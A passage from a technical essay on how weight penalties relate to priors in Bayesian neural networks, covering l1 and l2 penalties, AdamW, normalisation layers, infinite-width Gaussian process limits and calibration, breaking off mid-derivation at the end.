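Castillo and colleagues conclude that this posterior is "useless for uncertainty quantification", a judgement that applies when the true vector is sparse. If the 10,000 numbers came from a Laplace distribution with b = 1/4.29, the posterior would be exactly right, because the prior and the likelihood would both be correct. But a Laplace distribution describes a mostly zero vector badly. Its scale, b, has to be small enough to shrink the zeros and large enough to allow the few big values. The kink at zero lets the posterior's peak set small values to exactly zero without shrinking the big ones too much, but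 it does little for the rest of the posterior.

Their alternative is a prior that first selects which coefficients are nonzero and then gives only those a Laplace distribution. They proved that, under certain conditions on the inputs, its full posterior concentrates around the true coefficients at close to the best possible rate when these are sparse. However, the posterior is hard to compute, and the algorithms they surveyed handled at most hundreds or thousands of coefficients, far fewer than the number of weights in a modern network.

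### One penalty, several priors

Using a penalty that works well does not generally imply belief in the corresponding prior. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, pointed out that reading the penalty as a negative log-prior is only one possible Bayesian interpretation. When the data are a signal plus Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior also minimises the squared error plus some penalty, but that penalty generally differs from the negative log-prior.

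A small example shows how different the two can be. Suppose w is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and z equals w plus noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is then tanh(z). Now consider the penalised problem of minimising

(z − w)²/2 + φ(w), with φ(w) = w artanh(w) + ½ log(1 − w²) − w²/2,

over w between −1 and 1. The derivative of φ is artanh(w) − w, so setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives artanh(w) = z, and the solution is again tanh(z).

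Interpreting the penalty φ as a negative log-prior gives a density proportional to exp(−φ(w)), which is highest at zero and only 18% lower at ±1. The two-point prior puts no probability at or near zero. Yet for every possible observation, the MAP estimate under the density prior equals the posterior mean under the two-point prior, so one cannot tell from the estimates which prior was used.

The l2 penalty corresponds to the same Gaussian prior whether its estimate is read as the peak of the posterior or as its mean, because the two coincide in a Gaussian posterior. The l1 (lasso) estimate is not the posterior mean under any prior. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the slope of the posterior mean as a function of the observation z equals the posterior variance divided by σ². The lasso estimate, given by soft thresholding, has zero slope when |z| is below the threshold, so the posterior variance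 would have to be zero there. This happens only if the prior puts all its probability at one point, and then the posterior mean would be the same for every z. Since the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error, the lasso does not minimize that error even when the weights follow a Laplace distribution.

Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, extended the posterior-mean result from noisy signals to linear inverse problems, where the data are noisy linear combinations of the unknowns. Neither proof covers neural networks, but the linear cases are enough to refute the general inference from a penalty to its matching prior. If cross-validation selects an l1 penalty, this shows that the model predicts well with that penalty, but not that the weights follow a Laplace distribution.

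### The peak moves when the parameters change

A probability density measures probability per unit of the chosen scale, so the location of its peak depends on that scale. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner et al., 2023) illustrates this with a curve made of two bumps whose heights are exp(θ₁) and exp(θ₂). Each θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. The density of θ peaks at 0, which corresponds to a height of 1, but the density of the height itself is log-normal and peaks at exp(−1.44) ≈ 0.24. The most probable height therefore differs between the two densities, even though both assign the same probability to every event.

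Qiu and colleagues show that, in any model, a suitable change of parameters can turn any chosen setting into the MAP estimate. Averaging over the posterior avoids this problem because the integral has the same value in either set of parameters.

One possible response is to look for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. The objective then gains a term for the change of variables:

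log p(D | w) + log p(w) − ½ log det J(w).

Here J(w) is the average of AᵀA over a chosen distribution of inputs, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The extra term penalizes weight settings at which small changes alter the outputs a lot. On a synthetic regression problem with the correct prior and noise level, this objective gave lower test error than the ordinary MAP estimate and overfitted less. When Qiu and colleagues assumed ten times the true noise level, this objective underfitted badly, and the ordinary MAP estimate was much more stable.

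A more basic problem for neural networks is that some weight settings have an infinite score whatever the data. If two hidden units have identical weights, raising a weight of one and lowering the matching weight of the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the determinant is zero and the score is infinite. Nearly every network has such settings, because it has hidden units that can be swapped without changing the function.

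Qiu and colleagues therefore tested an approximation that penalises how far the outputs move when random noise is added to the weights. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% and lowered NLL from 0.18 to 0.15 and ECE from 2.6% to 2.1%. These gains are modest, and the added term works partly as a smoothness penalty, so they are weak evidence that the choice of parameters was harming the standard estimate. As a practical counterargument, Qiu and colleagues note that nobody reparametrises a network during training, and that researchers have developed architectures and training methods around the standard parameters.

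### Gaussian priors on factors

People sometimes change the parameters on purpose, as when they factorise a weight as w = uv. If u and v have independent Gaussian priors with variance s², the negative log-prior is (u² + v²)/(2s²) plus a constant. For a given w, the smallest value of the first term is |w|/s². Maximising the joint posterior over u and v therefore gives an l1 penalty on w, the same as a Laplace prior with b = s².

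Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proved the equivalence and used it to compute lasso estimates by alternating between a ridge regression for u with v fixed and one for v with u fixed. He also noted that the l2 penalties on the factors can correspond to Gaussian priors. Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, extended the proof to non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Every local minimum of the factorised objective corresponds to a local minimum of the l1 objective, so the factorisation adds no bad local minima.

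But w does not have a Laplace distribution under this prior. Finding the joint peak uses only the most probable pair (u, v) for each w. The distribution of w depends on all the pairs with that product, and there are relatively more of them when w is close to zero. With s = 1, w has variance 1, whereas the Laplace distribution that matches the penalty has b = 1 and variance 2. The density of w is infinite at zero, and 22% of its probability lies within 0.1 of zero, compared with 13% for a Laplace distribution with variance 1.

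Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are relative to the variance, is 3 for a Gaussian, 6 for a Laplace distribution and 9 for the product of two Gaussian factors. Training two factors with l2 penalties therefore gives the lasso's estimate, but averaging over posterior samples of the factors uses a heavier-tailed prior on w than the Laplace. Kolb and colleagues, while working out how to initialise factorised networks, calculated that the kurtosis is 3^D for a product of D Gaussian factors. The l2 penalties on the D factors correspond to a penalty on w proportional to |w|^(2/D), so with three factors small weights are penalised even more heavily, relative to large ones, than under the l1 penalty.

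An ordinary ReLU network already contains products of this kind. A hidden unit with incoming weights v and outgoing weight a contributes a × max(0, v·x) to the output. Multiplying v by a positive constant and dividing a by the same constant leaves this contribution unchanged. Among these rescalings, the l2 penalty (λ/2)(a² + ‖v‖²), where ‖v‖ is the length of v, is smallest when |a| = ‖v‖, and it then equals λ|a|‖v‖. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the l2 penalty therefore adds up the sizes of the units' contributions without squaring them, much as an l1 penalty would, and can remove whole units.

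### Gradient steps on an l1 penalty

Everything above assumes that training finds a minimum of the penalised objective. With an l1 penalty and plain gradient steps it usually doesn't, because weights jump back and forth across zero. Ziyin and Wang tested this on a lasso problem with uncorrelated inputs, which has an exact formula for its solution. They ran gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and kept the best of four learning rates from 0.001 to 1. Neither optimiser reached a sparse solution when applied directly to the l1 objective. With factorised weights, the results agreed with the formula at every level of sparsity.

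The factors approach zero smoothly, so a small threshold still saves training time. Ziyin and Wang suggest removing weights below about 0.001 in neural networks. Each training step of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 took less than 5% longer.

Plain gradient steps on an l1 penalty give a network weights close to a MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, but without the exact zeros that are the usual reason for choosing that prior. Setting small weights to zero after training produces zeros, but their number depends on the cutoff threshold as well as on the prior's scale b.

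### Weight decay in AdamW

For the l2 penalty the difficulty lies in the optimiser. Let g be the gradient of the average loss for a weight w, and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent on the loss plus (λ/2)w² takes the step

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

The right-hand side shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction and then takes a gradient step on the loss. This update is weight decay, so weight decay and the l2 penalty are the same under plain gradient descent.

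Adam divides each weight's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients, here written r. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull by r as well. Ignoring momentum, which averages recent gradients, the step is

w ← w − η(g + λw)/r.

A weight with large gradients therefore shrinks more slowly than a weight with small ones. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed applying the decay separately, and called the result AdamW:

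w ← w − ηg/r − ηλw.

They proved that no single l2 coefficient can reproduce these steps when r differs between weights. If r were constant over time, AdamW would stop moving where g + λrw = 0, which is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus (λ/2) Σ r_j w_j². Each weight would then have its own Gaussian prior, with variance 1/(Nλr_j). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for language models. With that value and N = 50,000, the prior standard deviation would be 0.14 for a weight with r = 0.01 and 0.014 for a weight with r = 1.

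Such a distribution is not a weight prior as defined here, because its widths depend on the training labels through the gradients and change at every step.

AdamW works better in practice than Adam with an l2 penalty, even though it is further from MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior. On image classification, Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW's test error was about 15% lower in relative terms, across a range of training lengths and learning-rate schedules. The best weight decay also depended less on the learning rate.

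Loshchilov and Hutter describe a different Bayesian interpretation of AdamW, due to Laurence Aitchison. In this theory, the best value of each weight drifts during training because the other weights keep changing, and the optimiser tracks it. Before the next batch is seen, the prediction for the best value is a Gaussian centred on (1 − κ) times the current estimate, and κ acts as decoupled weight decay. This Gaussian is a prior in the sense that it comes before the next batch of data, but it describes how the best value moves from one training step to the next and is not a distribution over the weights that generated the labels.

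### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that rescale their inputs. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling all the weights into the unit doubles both the input and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

The likelihood is then constant along every line from the origin in the space of those weights, apart from a small constant that implementations add for numerical safety. Halving the weights leaves the fit unchanged and cuts the l2 penalty to a quarter, and one can repeat this indefinitely. The penalised objective therefore has no minimum, so these weights have no MAP estimate.

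The posterior is still well defined in a normalised layer, but the scale of the prior does not affect its predictions. A Gaussian prior with equal variances makes every direction of the weight vector equally probable, whatever the value of s. A Laplace prior gives more probability to directions close to the axes, where a few weights dominate, and changing b does not alter this. The shape of the prior can therefore still affect posterior averaging.

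Yet the strength of weight decay matters when training such networks. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that weight decay works by changing the effective learning rate. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, and the half-length step then turns the doubled weight vector by only a quarter of the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², and decay raises it by keeping ‖w‖ small.

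The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Since the loss does not change along the line through the origin, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, and each plain gradient step makes the vector longer. The squared length grows by η²‖g‖² per step, and decay reduces it by about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two balance, each step turns the vector by an angle of

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling λ doubles the angle. Under the formula s² = 1/(Nλ), the same change would halve the prior scale s, but here it makes the network learn faster and more noisily.

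*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) tested this explanation. Without weight decay, the growing weights reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. In networks with batch normalisation, the schedule of effective learning rates accounted for nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new data. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so a penalty on its weights still limits the size of the scores and therefore the network's confidence.

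### Recent work on weight decay and training dynamics

Research since 2025 mostly treats weight decay as a control on the course of training. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) derives the expected size of a layer's weights under decoupled weight decay. The balance between growth and shrinkage differs from that of plain gradient descent, because Adam's division by r makes the length of an update, before multiplication by η, roughly independent of the gradient's size. If this length is c, the weights settle where

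‖w‖² = ηc²/2λ.

Most schedules reduce η towards the end of training. With λ fixed, the target length then falls too, and in normalised layers smaller weights mean larger gradients. AdamC, an earlier variant of AdamW, treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised and reduces λ in those layers in proportion to η, which keeps the target length constant. It produced more stable weight and gradient sizes than AdamW. The 2025 paper's own method, ScionC, applies the same rule to the Scion optimiser. It kept the sizes similarly stable and improved the model's performance. If the penalty were read as a prior, a falling λ would mean that the modeller's initial beliefs about the weights widen during training.

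Wang and Aitchison give a similar account, in which weight decay sets the number of recent steps over which AdamW averages its updates. Both accounts explain good values of λ by the learning rate and the length of training, without needing a prior.

Weight decay can also affect the training dynamics even when it is exactly an l2 penalty. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by gradient descent, using all of them at each step. They tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise to about that level during training and then hover there.

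An l2 penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should settle at 2/η − λ. With η and λ both at 0.02, the expected value is 99.98, but in a fully connected network the sharpness settled at about 80. Saether and colleagues attribute the gap to the constant pull towards the origin, which in these networks also points towards regions of lower curvature. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, they saw no such drop, but decay damped the oscillations in sharpness.

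These runs minimize the MAP objective for a Gaussian prior, so the algebraic correspondence is exact. But the objective has many minima and does not determine which one training approaches. The penalty influences this by changing the path the weights take. The experiments used small networks and little data, so the figure of 80 may not apply to large models.

### What may still be called a prior

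The word "prior" is accurate when the modeller fixed a distribution over the weights before seeing the labels and the result depends on the data only through Bayes' rule. By that standard, common training procedures differ in how much of the prior they preserve.

| Procedure | Prior on the weights |
|---|---|
| l2 penalty, plain gradient descent | Gaussian with variance 1/(Nλ), if training reaches a minimum |
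| l1 penalty, solved exactly | Laplace with b = 1/(Nλ) |
| l2 penalty on factors u and v | Gaussian on each factor, and a product of Gaussians on w |
| AdamW | None: the implied widths depend on the gradients |
| Weight decay before a normalisation layer | None from the decay: λ sets the effective learning rate |

This difference affects uncertainty estimates from a trained network. The Laplace approximation, for instance, needs a value for the prior variance. If the network was trained with plain gradient descent and an l2 penalty and has no normalisation layers, 1/(Nλ) is the value consistent with its training. After training with AdamW, the formula lacks this justification, and the weights are not at the peak of the posterior it defines. The modeller then has to choose the prior variance separately, for example by maximising the evidence or by checking predictions on held-out data.

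Samplers such as HMC avoid the problem because the modeller includes the prior density directly in the posterior. The prior's scale and shape are then explicit assumptions about the weights, but a prior that looks reasonable for each weight can still imply strange functions when a network combines millions of them.

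## What a prior on weights implies about the network's outputs

A network's weights affect its predictions only through the function f(x, w) they define, so different weights that define the same function make the same predictions. For posterior averaging, a weight prior therefore matters only through the functions it makes probable. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) write in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a weight prior "in isolation, has no meaning".

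To see which functions a prior favours, one can draw weights from it, plot the resulting function and repeat. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, does this for networks with one input and 1,000 hidden units. The curves are gentle when the weights on the input have a standard deviation of 1, and much wigglier when it is 5. A modeller may well have a view on how wiggly the true function is, but probably not on the value of any single weight.

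### The variance of a weighted sum

In a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of H units and no biases, hidden unit j receives the sum a_j = Σ u_ji x_i and outputs h_j = φ(a_j), where φ is a nonlinear function. The network's output is f(x) = Σ v_j h_j.

Let the weights u_ji be independent under the prior, with mean zero and variance s². Squaring a_j produces terms such as u_j1 u_j2 x_1 x_2, which average to zero because the weights are independent. Only the squares remain, so

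Var(a_j) = s² Σ x_i².

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. If each input is about 1 in size and s = 1, then a_j has a standard deviation of about 55, and a tanh unit would almost always output a value close to −1 or 1. Dividing the prior variance by n makes the variance of a_j equal to the average squared input, however many inputs there are.

The same reasoning applies to the output, whose variance is H × Var(v_j) × E[h²], where E denotes an average over the prior. Setting Var(v_j) = ω²/H, for some constant ω, keeps the output variance at ω²E[h²] for any width.

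In a deep network, an error in the prior's scale compounds with each layer. A ReLU unit passes on half of its mean squared input, so a layer of H such units whose weights have prior standard deviation s multiplies the variance by Hs²/2. With H = 100 and s = 1, ten layers multiply it by about 10^17, and a softmax would then give nearly all the probability to one class. A prior variance of 2/H keeps the variance constant across layers. This calculation doesn't depend on the prior's shape, so a Laplace prior needs the same variance, which means b = 1/√H.

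### Wide networks become Gaussian processes

Matching the variances keeps the outputs at a sensible size. Neal showed in the 1990s that these variances also determine the whole prior over functions when the hidden layer is very wide.

Fix an input x. The output is a sum of H terms v_j h_j(x), which are independent of one another and have the same distribution, because every hidden unit has its own weights drawn from the same prior. Each term has mean zero and variance ω²E[h²]/H. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as H grows. For two inputs x and x′, the same theorem applies to pairs of terms, and the two outputs become jointly Gaussian with covariance

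k(x, x′) = ω² E[φ(u·x) φ(u·x′)],

where u holds the weights into one hidden unit. The argument works for any finite set of inputs. A distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, and its covariance function k determines how smooth the functions are and how far they vary.

In the infinite-width limit, the prior on the output weights affects the distribution over functions only through its variance. A Gaussian prior with s² = ω²/H and a Laplace prior with 2b² = ω²/H therefore give the same distribution over functions. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) states this result for any independent prior with finite variance, and adds that the posterior also converges under mild conditions. Posterior averaging then gives the same predictions and uncertainty under both priors in the limit.

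Neal notes that in deeper networks the central limit theorem applies to each hidden layer in turn. If the layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting with the first, each step needs only independent weights with finite variance, so Laplace weights should again give the Gaussian limit.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The weights in a layer are independent, with mean zero and a common distribution whose variance is finite and proportional to 1/width.
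- The hidden units have finite mean squared output. Tanh units always do, because they are bounded. ReLU units do if their incoming weights have finite variance.
- The prior scale is a fixed number.
- The number of inputs stays the same as the hidden layers grow.

Under the Laplace prior above, the MAP estimate sets every output weight to zero once the network is wide enough for a given training set, while posterior averaging still learns from the data. The penalty on the output weights is (√(2H)/ω) Σ |v_j|, so its slope with respect to each weight grows with the width H. Suppose the hidden units are tanh and the noise variance is σ². No hidden unit's output exceeds 1 in size, so at v = 0 the slope of the data-fit term with respect to any output weight is at most Σ |y_n|/σ² in size. With 100 training targets of size 1 and σ = ω = 1, that bound is 100. The penalty's slope reaches 100 at H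 = 5,000, and in any wider network the MAP estimate of every output weight is zero, whatever the pattern in the data.

### Where the shape of the prior survives

The first-layer weights are an exception because the number of inputs does not grow. The covariance k averages over the full distribution of u, so the shape of that distribution can matter. With ReLU units, two inputs and first-layer weights of variance 1, the outputs at the perpendicular points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of 0.32 under the Gaussian prior. Rotating both points by 45 degrees leaves this unchanged, because the Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. Under the Laplace prior, the correlation is 0.25 for the original points and 0.375 for the rotated ones. The Laplace prior therefore depends on the choice of input axes, which can make sense if the inputs are separate quantities such as age and blood pressure.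 With thousands of inputs of similar size, the central limit theorem also applies to the sum entering each unit, and the difference between the priors fades.

An uncertain prior scale also changes the infinite-width limit if the output weights share it. *Computing with Infinite Networks* notes that the Gaussian process analysis applies for fixed hyperparameters, the settings of the prior such as its scale. As in the Bayesian lasso, one can treat a Laplace weight as a Gaussian weight with an exponentially distributed variance. If each output weight draws its own variance, the variances average out over many units and the limit is the usual Gaussian process. If all the output weights share one draw, the output at any given input has a Laplace distribution even at infinite width. Each weight has the same Laplace prior in both cases, so the difference comes from the dependence between the weights.

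The third exception is a prior with infinite variance, such as the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + (w/c)²). The sum of H independent Cauchy variables of width c is also Cauchy, with width Hc, so the prior's width has to shrink as 1/H instead of 1/√H to keep the sum's width fixed. The sum never becomes Gaussian because a few terms dominate it. With H = 10,000 and c = 1/H, the chance that at least one output weight exceeds 1 in absolute value is 47%, and it stays near that level as H grows. For the same H, the chance is below 10^−50 under a Laplace prior with variance 1/H and smaller still under a Gaussian prior with the same variance.

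Neal argues that the choice between a Gaussian and a Cauchy prior affects what a network can learn. In the Gaussian limit, every output weight shrinks to zero, so no single hidden unit matters. Under a Cauchy prior, some units keep a large effect and can represent features found in the data. However, nobody has a feasible way to compute directly with the Cauchy prior's limiting process, whereas matrix operations suffice for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise.

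A Laplace prior does not have this benefit. Its variance is finite, so in a very wide network the resulting prior on the outputs is approximately a Gaussian process, as it is with a Gaussian prior on the weights.

### Finite width and the effect of depth

In real networks, which have finite width, even Gaussian weights produce outputs with heavy tails. Vladimirova and colleagues proved that hidden units become heavier-tailed in deeper layers (summarised by Arbel and colleagues). For Gaussian weights, *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Chang, 2021) describes the units as Gaussian in the first layer, sub-exponential in the second and sub-Weibull in later layers. Sub-exponential tails are no heavier than those of an exponential distribution, while sub-Weibull tails can be heavier.

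The reason is that a signal passing through several layers is multiplied by a weight in each. A product of ℓ standard Gaussian weights can exceed a large value t most easily if each factor is about t^(1/ℓ) in size. The probability of that is roughly

exp(−(ℓ/2) t^(2/ℓ)).

For ℓ = 1 this is the Gaussian tail, exp(−t²/2). For ℓ = 2 it is exp(−t), which decays like a Laplace tail, and for ℓ = 3 it decays more slowly still. With Laplace weights, the exponent contains t^(1/ℓ), so ℓ layers of Laplace weights give the same type of tail as 2ℓ layers of Gaussian weights.

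These results describe extremely large outputs. They are compatible with the Gaussian limit because in a wide network the heavy tail begins so far out that it holds almost no probability. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, roughly indicates how wide a network must be for its outputs to be close to Gaussian. The table shows the output's kurtosis at one input for ReLU networks without biases. All weights are Gaussian except in the middle column, where the output weights are Laplace.

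| Units per hidden layer | One hidden layer, Gaussian | One hidden layer, Laplace output weights | Ten hidden layers, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.30 | 173 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 3.03 | 3.15 |

With 100 units per hidden layer, going from one hidden layer to ten changes the kurtosis of the outputs far more than going from Gaussian to Laplace output weights. For Gaussian weights, the kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/H)^L with L hidden layers of H units each, so the ratio of depth to width largely determines how far the prior over outputs is from Gaussian.

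Arbel and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether it is good to be close to the limit. In some work the limiting Gaussian process was better calibrated than the finite network, and in other work finite networks performed better. Fortuin quotes MacKay's question of whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water", since people choose neural networks because they can represent more than a Gaussian process does. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, similarly argue that large Bayesian networks with convenient priors lose the ability to learn layered representations of the data. They don't think avoiding the limit is enough, because the resulting priors over functions are poorly understood and generally a bad model of real data.

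### Functions drawn from a standard Gaussian prior

If every weight in ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, is drawn from a standard Gaussian prior (s = 1), the network typically gives high probability to the same few classes for all the CIFAR-10 training images. Other draws favour other classes, and the average probability over 100 draws is close to 10% for each class.

Checking the prior's predictions one image at a time therefore misses the problem. Suppose each draw from the prior picks one of the ten classes at random and assigns it to every image. Any given image then has a 10% prior probability of showing a cat, which is reasonable. But the prior also implies that any two images share a label, while in CIFAR-10 only about one pair in ten does.

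In a plain ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies every score by c^L. A smaller prior scale therefore lowers the network's confidence but doesn't change which class has the highest score.

The preference arises because random layers map different inputs to similar signals. In a wide, fully connected ReLU network, two perpendicular inputs produce signals with a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. By the tenth layer, a single draw of the weights gives both inputs similar scores. After the first layer, these correlations depend on the prior only through its variance, so replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace prior in those layers would not lower them. The connections that skip layers in ResNet-20 weaken the effect, but its draws still show a similar pattern when the prior variance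 is scaled to the size of each layer. The prior is therefore one possible reason that posteriors have often been found to predict better at temperatures below 1.

Wilson and Izmailov defend broad Gaussian priors by arguing that the architecture supplies the useful structure. They drew weights from the prior for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. At every prior scale they tried, the network's scores were more strongly correlated for two images of the same handwritten digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. An l2 penalty added only another 2%.

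To test which labellings the prior makes probable, Wilson and Izmailov replaced increasing shares of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and estimated the evidence, p(D). The evidence fell as the share of random labels rose, even though the network could fit fully random labels perfectly. The prior therefore gives some probability to almost any labelling, but more to orderly ones.

This evidence is compatible with the one-class draws, because the scores of all images can be strongly correlated even if those of the same digit are correlated slightly more. Some of the similarity between images of the same digit is also already present in the pixels. The experiments show that convolutional structure is valuable, but they don't show that the Gaussian prior adds the right amount of uncertainty to it.

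Wilson and Izmailov's other reply is that data quickly override a prior preference for particular classes. For example, suppose there are ten classes and 99.9% of the prior lies on functions that give one class a probability of 0.99 for every image and divide the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The other 0.1% of the prior lies on functions that give the correct class a probability of 0.5. After ten labelled images, one from each class, the likelihood is about 3 × 10^−27 for any function of the first kind and 0.001 for any of the second, so nearly all of the posterior lies on the functions that give the correct class a probability of 0.5.

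The reply is convincing for a defect this crude, because almost any labelled data contradict it. If useful functions had a prior probability of, say, 10^−40, the reply would fail and more labels would be needed. The reply also does not cover features of the prior that the labels do not test, such as how the functions behave far from the training images.

### Judging a prior together with its likelihood

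The same weight prior can be harmless in one network and extreme in another, and its effect also depends on the data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, present this as a general principle of statistics. In their example of estimating a success rate from 75 trials, the choice of prior needs little care if 40 trials succeed but can determine the estimate if all 75 do.

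A broad prior is not always cautious. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But known differences in the sex ratio between groups are mostly well under one point, and a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the estimate to 0.007 points. A uniform prior would have worked well with the same sample size if the effect were five points or more.

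Gelman and colleagues recommend asking whether the prior could generate the kind of data one expects to see. The standard Gaussian prior fails this test for ResNet-20 because it puts almost all the photographs in a collection into one class, which no one expects. A prior that makes classification scores very large also fails. In a two-class model, a Gaussian score with a standard deviation of 10 gives a class probability below 0.05 or above 0.95 in 77% of draws.

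They also argue that the prior can matter however much data there is, because some combinations of parameters in complex models stay undetermined. In a neural network, changing some of these combinations leaves the function the same everywhere. Changing others alters the predictions only on inputs unlike the training data, where the prior still determines the uncertainty.

### Belief or technical device

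In the traditional Bayesian view, a prior states what someone believes before seeing the data. Fortuin argues that choosing the right prior matters because the guarantees that make Bayesian inference attractive, such as optimal decisions, can fail when the prior is wrong. A standard Gaussian has this problem even if it is called uninformative, because most of its probability lies in a thin shell that rarely reflects anyone's knowledge.

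Neal's work shows how a weight prior can express beliefs about the function. If the modeller doesn't know how wiggly the function should be, they can give the scale of the input weights its own prior, spanning several orders of magnitude. If they suspect that some inputs are irrelevant, they can give each input a separate scale, so that fitting the data can shrink all the weights on an irrelevant input together. The modeller can check these beliefs by drawing functions from the prior.

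The 1/H scaling also makes sense on this reading. Doubling the number of hidden units adds no information about the world, so the modeller's belief about the function should stay the same. For that to happen, the prior on each weight has to become narrower.

The argument for treating the prior as a technical device starts with the size of modern networks. Rochussen and Fortuin point out that individual weights have no interpretation, so it is extremely hard to choose priors on them that lead to sensible predictions. Hidden units can also swap places without changing the function, so a weight has no fixed role. Arbel and colleagues describe a common alternative, which is to treat the prior as a soft constraint that stabilises the computation. They add that no theory favours the Gaussian, which is the default largely because its mathematics is well understood. This description fits how people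 usually choose penalty strengths, which is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data.

Gelman and colleagues prefer to classify priors by the information they contain rather than as subjective or objective, which seems the most useful approach for neural networks. An independent Gaussian or Laplace prior on millions of weights contains some information, mainly about the size and smoothness of the outputs, and much of the rest comes from the architecture. Such a prior is hard to defend as anyone's complete belief about a task, so some researchers instead fit weight priors to a chosen distribution over functions.

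If the prior is treated as a device, a posterior probability of 0.9 is no one's considered degree of belief, and its calibration has to be checked on data. Choosing a prior by its evidence (marginal likelihood) also becomes risky, because the evidence can strongly favour one of two priors that give almost the same predictions. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 cuts the evidence about tenfold while leaving the posterior practically unchanged.

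## How weight penalties change the confidence of a single trained network

When a network is trained to its MAP estimate, the prior affects predictions only through the penalty it adds to the training loss. In classification, this penalty affects confidence mainly by limiting the size of the network's scores.

### Why confidence keeps growing

In a two-class classifier, the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The loss on that example is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Once the classifier gets every training example right, all the margins are positive, and doubling the scores lowers the loss on every example. No finite scores minimise the loss, so without a penalty the weights tend to keep growing as long as training continues. A penalty stops the growth where its pull towards zero balances the remaining gain in fit. *Implicit bias produces neural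 scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the overall size of the weights rose steadily during training without weight decay, but not with it.

Larger scores do no harm during training if the classifier gets every training example right, but it will make mistakes on a test set. Suppose a classifier gets all its training examples and 90% of its test examples right, and every margin has the same size, positive for right answers and negative for mistakes.

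| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test NLL | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Test accuracy is 90% in every row. The training loss is lowest in the last row, while the test NLL is lowest in the first.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, use margins to explain why calibration on the training data is a poor predictor of calibration on new data. With K classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. A correct prediction's confidence is within (K − 1) exp(−margin) of 1. When every training example is classified correctly, the training ECE is therefore at most (K − 1) times the average of exp(−margin), which goes to zero as the margins grow. A misclassified test example has a negative margin, so it adds more than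 1 to the sum of exp(−margin) over the test set, and nothing in training pushes that margin up. In their experiments with a small network on CIFAR-10, the Muon optimiser produced unusually large training margins, and the training ECE fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

### A logistic example

Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Every input is 1, and all N training labels agree. The negative log-likelihood is N log(1 + exp(−w)), which pulls w upwards with strength N(1 − p). A Gaussian prior with variance 1 pulls it back with strength w, and a Laplace prior with variance 1 pulls it back with strength 1/b = 1.41. The MAP estimates therefore satisfy

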